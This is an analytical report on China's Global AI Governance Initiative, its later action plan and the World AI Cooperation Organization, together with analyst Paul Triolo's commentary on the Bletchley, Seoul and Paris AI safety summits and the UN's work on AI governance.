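# Paul Triolo on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and international AI diplomacy

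## Who Paul Triolo is and what China proposed in October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles for international rules on AI. Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and China has since built on it with an action plan in 2025 and an international organisation in 2026. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst in Washington, follows that effort as an adviser to companies and a public commentator. "AI governance" means the laws, technical standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use AI.

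### Triolo's career and interests

Triolo trained as an electrical engineer and worked for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. He then spent more than 25 years in the US government. There he analysed China's rise as a technology power and advised senior policymakers, according to his company biography, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. An older biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine, adds that he provided analysis to the president. In CSIS's *Paul Triolo*, an interview for a Washington think tank, he said he moved into policy because few people understood both an industry and the policies that affect it, and he happened to be able to fill that role.

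After government he founded and ran the technology practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He is now a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. He has also helped make Chinese policy documents available in English. In August 2017 he, Graham Webster, Rogier Creemers and Elsa Kania published a full translation of China's New Generation AI Development Plan through DigiChina, a translation project at the think tank New America. The plan set goals of "major breakthroughs" by 2025 and global leadership in AI by 2030. Henshall (2023) linked to the DigiChina translation when explaining those goals in the TIME article *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*.

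Triolo is also an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's centre for the study of China. According to *Paul Triolo*, his profile at the University of California San Diego's 21st Century China Center, he has taken part in Track 2 dialogues with China on subjects including semiconductors, export controls and AI. In these unofficial talks, scholars, business people and former officials test ideas that governments cannot yet discuss openly. He therefore knows some of the people whose proposals he assesses, which gives him access that most commentators lack and perhaps some sympathy for dialogue itself.

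His firm has a commercial stake in the subject because what the US and China allow across their borders directly affects its clients. These include semiconductor companies and firms in the AI supply chain, according to the disclosure in The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*. Open to Debate's *Paul Triolo* describes him as the client lead for several AI companies. Triolo opposes broad technology controls on China. In columns for The China Project, the news site that also published his *This is the state of generative AI in China*, he argued that the American chip rules would have many unintended consequences and that restrictions on memory chips would hurt US and allied companies as well as the Chinese targets. He also thought the American approach might leave Chinese AI companies stronger. He disliked the chip controls before China wrote its objection to them into a global initiative. That history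 and his firm's stake are relevant to his reading of Chinese diplomacy, though they don't make it wrong.

### The announcement and its timing

Xi spoke at the third Belt and Road Forum, which marked ten years of China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. AI was a side matter for many foreign observers. *Analyzing the Latest Xi-Putin Meeting and China's Belt and Road Forum* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2023), for example, singled out Xi's meeting with the Russian president. The Chinese government gave the announcement more weight. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, placed the initiative beside Xi's three earlier "global initiatives" on development, security and civilisation.

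On 17 October, the day before the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its year-old restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text under five agenda items, on subjects including technology for sustainable development, biological weapons and cybercrime. The UN issued the document on 30 October. On 1 November, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with China among the guests.

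Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the timing helped China set the tone before the British meeting and before the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, resumed its talks on AI. The evidence that Beijing chose the date for this purpose is circumstantial. An anniversary forum attended largely by developing countries was also the obvious place to promise those countries a larger voice. The chip rules of 17 October can hardly have prompted a text that was ready the next morning. Huang traced the complaint further back. In November 2022 the Chinese foreign ministry had already denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, in a position paper on AI ethics submitted in Geneva. In July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council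 that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive small clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony.

### The clauses and the interests behind them

The Initiative fills two pages, with a preamble and eleven points. Most of China's complaints are in the fourth point, which says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems matters a good deal to China because it rules out one-party government as a ground for withholding technology. In the same point, China opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting the global supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The drafters named no country, but the United States was the one restricting chips. The state-run Global Times quoted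 experts as saying that Western rule-making on AI mostly protects Western interests.

The Chinese original is blunter than the official English. *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the version published by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, objects to "maliciously" (*eyi*) obstructing development and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The English omits the word both times. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, because a Chinese official used the stronger wording with foreign reporters five weeks later, at a briefing on 24 November. *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration listed the document's "Chinese proposals" as equality and mutual benefit, respect for sovereignty, open source, and opposition to the malicious blockade of the supply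 chain. The foreign ministry's list of core components on launch day had left out the last three. Gao's list is probably the better guide to what China's AI regulators cared about, and the ministry's to what its diplomats thought would appeal abroad.

The fourth point also calls for open source, which serves China's interest in catching up. Huang judged that China was falling behind on the most advanced systems, and a country that is behind gains when others publish their models and methods. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, made much the same point to Henshall about China's defence of open release at Bletchley. He said China benefits from the practice, while some in the West had begun to worry that it lets anyone misuse powerful models. The call for open source fit poorly with China's conduct at home, where, as ChinaTalk's editor pointed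 out, the Cyberspace Administration had recently banned Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

China's second point was that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. The Chinese version again goes further, requiring suppliers to accept the host country's legal jurisdiction and condemning the use of *advantages* in AI technology for manipulation, a criticism directed at whoever leads the field. Huang connected the clause to the fear of losing control over information that Chinese policymakers had voiced after the release of ChatGPT. He also noticed that in July Zhang had spoken of fitting rules to each country's conditions, whereas the October text made national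 sovereignty a separate principle.

A foreign government could also cite China's second point against Chinese exporters if Wang (2026) is right. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang argues that Chinese models have the Communist Party's information controls built in and can reproduce them at scale wherever people adopt the models.

The last of the eleven points addresses developing countries. In it, China called for them to have more representation in AI governance and equal rights, opportunities and rules, and for assistance to close the gap both in AI and in the capacity to govern it. China also supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but it did not yet propose the institution's powers, members or budget, or give a sum or date for the assistance. China has a clear interest in working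 through the UN, where developing countries are the majority. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, where much of the early work on AI principles took place. Huang thought that China was courting developing countries as a champion of equal access while using their support to resist American chip policy. He pointed to Xi's proposal that August for an AI study group among the BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies. He also thought the appeal was strong because many Western efforts did centre on affluent countries that produce AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar interpretation, that the Initiative responds to Western-led efforts and tries to give the Global South a framework.

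That work also describes the Initiative as reserving international cooperation on AI to states, but the official text welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals alongside governments, and its ninth point encourages "multiple stakeholders" to take part. Wang's milder criticism, that China's approach to AI governance gives limited attention to actors outside government, fits the document better. The Initiative gives no one outside government a seat or vote, and the ninth point also calls for consensus and full respect for differences in national policy. Rules made on those terms could hardly bind a government that objected to them, which suits a state with its own extensive system of AI regulation.

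China's proposals on risk were the closest to what Western governments were then proposing. The fifth point calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with stricter or lighter management depending on a system's tier and category. China also wanted developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. Elsewhere in the initiative, it called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and for restraint in military AI, "especially" by major countries. China wanted recognition as a responsible developer, and it could endorse risk management abroad with little sacrifice because it already had what Huang considered arguably the most ambitious AI regulations anywhere. The text does not specify who would run the tests, which results would count as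 dangerous or what would happen to a model that failed.

The remaining points cover privacy, non-discrimination, ethics review and the use of AI to police AI. They resemble statements that many governments had already signed, and China's record is a reason to give them less weight. Huang noted that in 2021 China joined a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned China's own practices.

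### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". AI safety usually means preventing harm from the system itself, such as through a malfunction or a loss of human control. Security usually means protection against an adversary, and in Chinese politics it also covers the stability of society and the state. A translator into English has to choose between the two words, even when the Chinese official who wrote *anquan* did not choose between their meanings.

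The word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", occurs six times in the Initiative, and the official translators chose "security" or "secure" every time. This is natural in "data security" but changes the sense elsewhere. The first point makes *shehui anquan*, the safety or security of society, a condition of AI development. The English has "social security", which most readers will take to mean pensions and benefits. In the preamble, China wants AI technologies to become more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", where "safe" would have been at least as good a translation. The ambiguity matters most in the final point, on the UN institution, which would coordinate "development, security, and governance". The Chinese could describe a body for AI safety, which might study dangerous model behaviour, or a body for AI security, which might deal with cyberattacks, hostile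 propaganda or access to chips, or one that does both.

Huang noticed that earlier Chinese statements in English had used "safety", and he suggested that the switch to "security" could indicate a move away from ethics and safety language towards more pragmatic concerns. The foreign ministry's English summary also used "security", so the choice was probably not one translator's habit. But the Chinese term can mean either, so a change in the English alone is weak evidence of a change in policy.

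The difficulty remained in July 2026, when Triolo and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, recorded a conversation in Beijing with the host Kaiser Kuo. The programme notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) list *anquan* as an "untranslatable problem" and describe *kekong*, "controllable", as another term with many meanings. Both ideas appear together in the Initiative's preamble, which a foreign safety researcher can read as expressing a shared worry about losing control of powerful AI, and a Chinese regulator as a mandate to supervise what chatbots tell the public.

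### Could the risk clauses stand alone?

Huang's advice depended on separating the parts of the document. He wanted democracies to work with China on specific shared dangers, as they had on climate and nuclear weapons. These included dangers from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. He also wanted democracies to offer poorer countries safe access to AI, so that those countries would not have to rely on forums where China held undue influence. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a compatible case to Henshall, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations. Drexel was doubtful, saying that American diplomats often complain that China puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of issues of common interest.

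Gao's remarks in November support Drexel on this point. "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" he asked, in Geopolitechs' translation, and he questioned how anyone could talk of common governance while barriers to development remained. This links the risk clauses to the complaint about chips, which Huang had hoped to set aside. At the same briefing, however, Liu Bochao of the industry ministry promised to follow up on an agreement between the two governments to open a dialogue on AI. They had reached that agreement only weeks after Washington tightened the controls. China was evidently willing to start talking before its complaint about chips was resolved, though Gao had signaled that the subject would come up.

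No comment by Triolo on the Initiative from October or November 2023 has been found. His earliest detailed published analysis of it found so far is in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, which Brookings published in October 2024, a year after Xi's speech. He wrote it with Joshua Meltzer about the safety meetings that began in Britain.

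## From Bletchley to Paris and the United Nations, November 2023 to 2025

The decision to invite China to the first safety meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, divided Britain's governing party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider the invitation, and he replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), Beijing had accepted but seemed to be keeping open the option to withdraw at the last minute, particularly after the new American chip controls.

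China did attend, and Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Wu repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative's point that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel, speaking to Henshall, took this as a reference to the chip rules. Later that day China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Drexel suspected that taking part in safety talks might simply give China time to develop its own AI. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

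### The case for linked safety institutes

In October 2024, in an article for the Washington think tank Brookings, Meltzer and Triolo argued that this "Bletchley process" could become a building block for wider cooperation. They placed most of their hope in the institutes. By their count, seven countries had set one up, and at the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to link their institutes in a network. Nearly all of the cooperation would be voluntary. The institutes would share methods and work towards common tests for frontier models, developers would publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to release a model, and governments would meet regularly to check progress.

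Meltzer and Triolo thought that a looser arrangement of this kind could keep pace with the technology. Britain had also commissioned a scientific report on AI risk, modeled on the UN's climate assessments. Meltzer and Triolo wanted something quicker and less formal, because AI models change faster than the climate.

Meltzer and Triolo acknowledged that much was missing. The institutes were not regulators, and governments had not agreed which risks were too high or how to verify that a developer had reduced them. The promises companies made in Seoul were mostly less specific than those American firms had already given the White House, which covered adversarial testing ("red teaming") and watermarks for AI-generated content. The Seoul promises went further in one respect: companies agreed to name risks they would consider intolerable. The organisers had also added innovation and inclusivity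 to the agenda, but Meltzer and Triolo thought the process had to stay focused on safety to succeed.

They also called the process "somewhat fragile", chiefly because of the American election that November. They expected Kamala Harris to keep funding the work. The Republicans had promised to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, and Meltzer and Triolo could not tell how a second Trump administration would regard the process or China's part in it. The network's design also made it fragile, since it was voluntary and had no treaty to protect it if a government changed its policy.

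### Why China did not sign in Seoul

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Meltzer and Triolo wrote that the reason was "not entirely clear" but that not signing could signal reluctance to join mechanisms China saw as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance.

They did not mention a simpler explanation, which is that China was not invited to the virtual session on 21 May where leaders adopted the Declaration. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley and invited China only to the ministers' meeting on 22 May. Only ten countries and the EU signed the Declaration. China's absence from that list is therefore very weak evidence of reluctance.

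The statement that ministers issued the next day is a better test. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the talks on safety. But China is not on the official list of signatories, so it probably did decline this text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* says Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, which appears to be a mistake.

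It is harder to say whether China declined because the text was Western-centric. The leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The first would have given China plenty to object to, because in it the leaders endorsed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, welcomed the OECD's AI principles and promised to "protect and promote democratic values". The ministers left all of that out of their statement, which India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were willing to sign.

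The ministers did accept a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries. They also planned to share test data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". China had no national institute at the time, and its government may not have wanted to commit its developers to outside testing. It may also have preferred to negotiate at the UN, where it was about to propose its own resolution.

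In September 2024 China declined to sign another text from a Seoul summit, this time on military AI. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) tentatively attributes this to "strategic reasons". India and Israel did not sign either. Meltzer and Triolo were right to hedge about a general Chinese aversion to Western-led mechanisms. The refusal in Seoul is weak evidence for one, since China had signed at Bletchley and would sign again in Paris.

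### Zhipu's signature

On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese language model developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the promises on intolerable risk described above. Meltzer and Triolo assumed that Beijing had approved Zhipu's signing and called it a likely "trial balloon". They thought Chinese regulators wanted to see what would happen if they let leading companies sign such promises, even where the government itself was reluctant to sign.

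Later events fit this reading fairly well. The British government added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that several were Chinese. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names two, 01.AI and MiniMax. It also describes a domestic version of the commitments, which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed through an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry.

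But Meltzer and Triolo cited no official or document to show that regulators had approved Zhipu's signature, let alone planned it as a trial. If Zhipu wanted foreign customers, it had its own reasons to appear beside leading American developers. Singer and colleagues place the larger companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent on the domestic list, and only Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax on the international one. If regulators were running a trial, they seem to have decided they preferred their biggest companies to make such promises at home.

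### Paris and the change in Washington

Meltzer and Triolo had called the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, critical to the future of the process. Before it met, Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order within hours. His vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation, as DW (2025) reported.

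Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had started the process. A British government spokesperson quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* complained that the text contained little on global governance.

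Meltzer and Triolo had identified the American election as the main political risk, and the result was as damaging as they had feared. The US safety institute's founding director soon resigned. Singer and colleagues write that the United States had promised the international network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the institute kept many of its core functions.

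The US election does not explain everything that went wrong in Paris, because the loss of focus that Meltzer and Triolo had warned about was under way regardless of who won. French officials had told CSIS in 2024, well before the vote, that safety would be only one of five topics. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, concluded in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

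### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members. China was not one of them, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports several explanations that were circulating at the time. Chinese ministries might have been slow to agree on an institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

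There is good evidence of delay on the Chinese side. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese experts were openly enthusiastic about an institute by June 2024. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* (safety or security). Over the following months rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, but the government announced nothing. This delay does not rule out that the organisers also excluded China.

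Chinese institutions responded by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event in Paris. The network of existing bodies includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research centres under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and wrote that it had government support. A document shared at the launch proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also gave the UN the central role in consultations and the safety institutes a supporting role.

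In his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Graylin and colleagues, Triolo later called CnAISDA's emergence in Paris "an important milestone". That is a fair judgment about diplomacy, because foreign institutes now had a Chinese body to talk to and China had shown that it would discuss frontier risks outside the UN. CnAISDA was much less significant as a testing body. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and had over 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's member institutions did test models themselves, and their work became more important in 2026. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, although the experts involved seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risk.

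The notes to Triolo's July 2026 Sinica Podcast episode with Sacks and Kuo refer to Xi's language on safety "after China was frozen out of the Paris process", but do not attribute the phrase to any of the three. The phrase is wrong as a description of the Paris summit. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as Xi's special envoy, a far more senior figure than Wu at Bletchley. He addressed the summit, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, and China signed the statement. An attendee found the delegation "quite low-key", in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, but that describes how the delegation behaved, not whether it was excluded.

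The phrase "frozen out" makes more sense if "the Paris process" means the whole series of meetings and the network that grew out of it. The hosts kept China out of the leaders' session in Seoul, and China was not a founding member of the network. But "frozen out" implies that others excluded China, which the record on the network does not establish. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with Triolo's own account that China's safety body made its debut in Paris.

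### The United Nations track

On 1 July 2024, less than six weeks after the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries get the training, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI themselves. The South China Morning Post reported that the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March. Neither resolution was binding, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the Chinese one as largely symbolic.

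China used the UN both to work with Washington and to build a case against it. The Chinese resolution included a milder version of the Initiative's complaint about American technology controls. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Washington could accept. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, then told reporters that a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment. He also thanked the United States for its positive role and said he looked forward to closer cooperation.

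In August 2025 the General Assembly created two permanent mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would meet every year, starting in Geneva in 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements "mostly powerless" but capable of setting agendas.

American policy had by then reversed. On 24 September, the day before the Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, argued for rules made by international consensus and condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. The United States stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and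 Meta took part. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to push back.

CSIS reads China's support as an attempt to blunt American leadership and gain goodwill while Washington withdrew. China's position had also been consistent since Bletchley, and it required few concessions. The Dialogue cannot restrict Chinese developers, it leaves out military AI, and many participating governments insist on their sovereignty as firmly as China does. CSIS also pointed out that meaningful rules are difficult to make without the country that leads the technology, so the American refusal made the forum less useful to everyone, including China.

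Triolo has said little about the UN's work on AI, and no extended comment by him on the 2024 resolution or the 2025 meetings has been found. He and Meltzer mentioned the UN only in passing, as one of several places where governments were discussing AI. In Graylin and colleagues, to which Triolo also contributed, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote the longer assessment of the UN's work. The designers of the UN's scientific panel based it partly on the climate assessments. Britain had earlier adopted the same model for the safety summits, and Meltzer and Triolo doubted in their 2024 article that it could keep up with AI.

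## The Shanghai action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 and 2026

A month before the General Assembly created its panel and Dialogue, China proposed an international AI organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea on 26 July 2025 at the opening of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). The conference published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The White House had issued its own AI action plan three days earlier. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) notes that the American plan mentioned diplomacy only to call for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

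### The 13 points

Li urged countries to make AI widely available, innovate together and govern it jointly, according to Geopolitechs (2025). Concordia AI had staff in the hall, and its *Special Edition* (2025) found his main messages very similar to those of his speech a year before. The new part was the organisation, for which China tentatively suggested a headquarters in Shanghai and set three broad goals: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the AI gap between countries, and coordinating governance.

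The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in the English version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about building AI and spreading its use. China urged governments and companies to build data centres, clean power and networks, and to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public services. It also wanted them to share data, set up cross-border open-source communities and agree on standards for AI's energy and water use. Existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union would continue to handle technical standards, and the UN would be the "main channel" for digital governance.

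The safety measures are mostly in the tenth point. Some of them, such as testing by level of risk, repeat the 2023 Initiative. China now also proposed that countries share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses, and in the fifth point it added technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The twelfth point, on capacity building, says leading AI countries could build infrastructure with developing ones, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, assemble data sets and hold events where AI suppliers meet buyers. It also lists platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, through which one country could accept another's test results.

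The plan softens China's complaint about technology controls. It drops the Initiative's wording about monopolies and coercive measures, and only asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to allow an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Washington could have used the word "non-sensitive" to defend its chip rules. China's science minister, Yin Hejun, still raised technological monopolies at a ministers' meeting during the conference. The official translators also wrote "AI safety" where in 2023 they had preferred "security". Huang had suspected that the earlier wording signalled a retreat from safety concerns, but the change makes that look less likely.

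Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect. The plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and no ministry was publicly responsible for carrying it out. The text contains no deadlines or sums of money.

Triolo was in Shanghai that week and spoke to WIRED about the closed-door safety meetings and the American absence. Some prominent Americans attended in a private capacity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told the main forum that China and the United States needed to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Triolo also recorded an episode of the Sinica Podcast, *The World AI Conference in Shanghai*, with the investor Ryan Cunningham. The topics included China's role in global AI safety and the frameworks for managing it, but no assessment by Triolo of the 13 points or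 the proposed organisation has been found from that summer. The host, Kaiser Kuo, called Li's speech "bold" in the episode's introduction.

### From proposal to treaty

Xi took up the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, the day before the next WAIC opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

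According to a Reuters count cited in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), the signatories were China, 12 other Asian countries, 10 African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The Asian and African signatories included Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Kenya and Senegal. The United States and the other major Western democracies stayed out. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 signatories as countries of the Global South, though that label hardly fits Russia or Serbia.

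Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A Chinese official had privately told a Chatham House writer that Beijing planned a vast expansion. But the total was still 38 on 9 November, according to a foreign ministry statement carried by Xinhua, China's state news agency. WAICO had apparently added no members in the three months after its first, when it gained nine.

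The signed agreement enters into force after three countries ratify it, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through it article by article. China became the first when its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The foreign ministry was still promising to get the organisation into operation, although ChinaTechNews had reported in August that it had a secretariat in Shanghai.

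Any state can join if the Council, on which the members sit, approves. The Council is meant to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 38 members as few as 18 votes could be enough. Magliveras worries that if WAICO starts work with only three members, two would make a quorum and one alone could decide. His arithmetic is slightly off, because two-thirds of two is more than one, so both would have to agree unless one abstained. But he is right that an organisation this small would hardly be multilateral.

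The agreement confines WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, supporting open source, and aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras does not list inspecting or testing models among them. Members will pay according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and, if the Council approves, accept money from companies and individuals.

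António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, which lent China some of the UN's authority without giving the UN any control over WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative. But WAICO is a large change from 2023, when China supported discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI. It is an independent body that promises to work towards "convergence" with the UN process.

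### Xi's offers to developing countries

Xi opened the conference on 17 July, attending in person for the first time. He offered people from developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union. He promised wider use of MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system, as well.

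The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 26 for each of WAICO's 38 members if China reserved them all for members. Other parts of the package extend existing work. Basu mentions an AI cooperation centre for the BRICS countries that opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and another with Laos. Chinese state media had already publicised gifts of a version of MAZU to Mongolia and Djibouti, according to International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code*. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, which focuses on Asia, sees WAICO as mostly a "container" for things China was already doing country by country.

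Triolo, Samm Sacks and Kuo discussed these offers in Beijing shortly after the conference, in an episode of the Sinica Podcast. The episode notes mention "healthy skepticism about follow-through" but do not attribute it to any one of them, so it cannot be taken as Triolo's own view.

The offers may still appeal to governments that fear having no access to advanced AI. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that most countries have no frontier laboratory and that their leaders probably take the threat of exclusion more seriously than Washington does. They had reason to worry that summer, when sudden US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them, according to Semafor. Costigan also doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its own politics, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting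 Taiwan's effort to build a language model that depends less on Chinese data.

### Shanghai and Geneva

Ten days before the signing, on 6 and 7 July, the UN held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network. The UN had also received over 1,500 written submissions. In a publication with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin notes that most groups outside government ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments gave priority to capacity building. China was therefore offering governments roughly what they had asked for.

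A large Chinese delegation also spent four days of the week in Geneva arguing that free Chinese models were the future for most of the world, according to Semafor. Officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help their economies. The heads of the leading American AI companies and the Trump administration's main AI officials stayed away, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

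Graylin interprets the overlap in two ways. The competitive reading is that China built WAICO as a parallel institution to set standards and make members dependent before the UN produces anything binding. The complementary reading is that WAICO's programme of training, computing power and data closely matches the proposed UN fund, and the two could work together. He concludes that "the competitive reading is right about intent and the complementary reading about substance". He therefore advises outsiders to engage with WAICO, for example by seeking observer status, helping to write its testing standards and making its programmes compatible with the UN fund.

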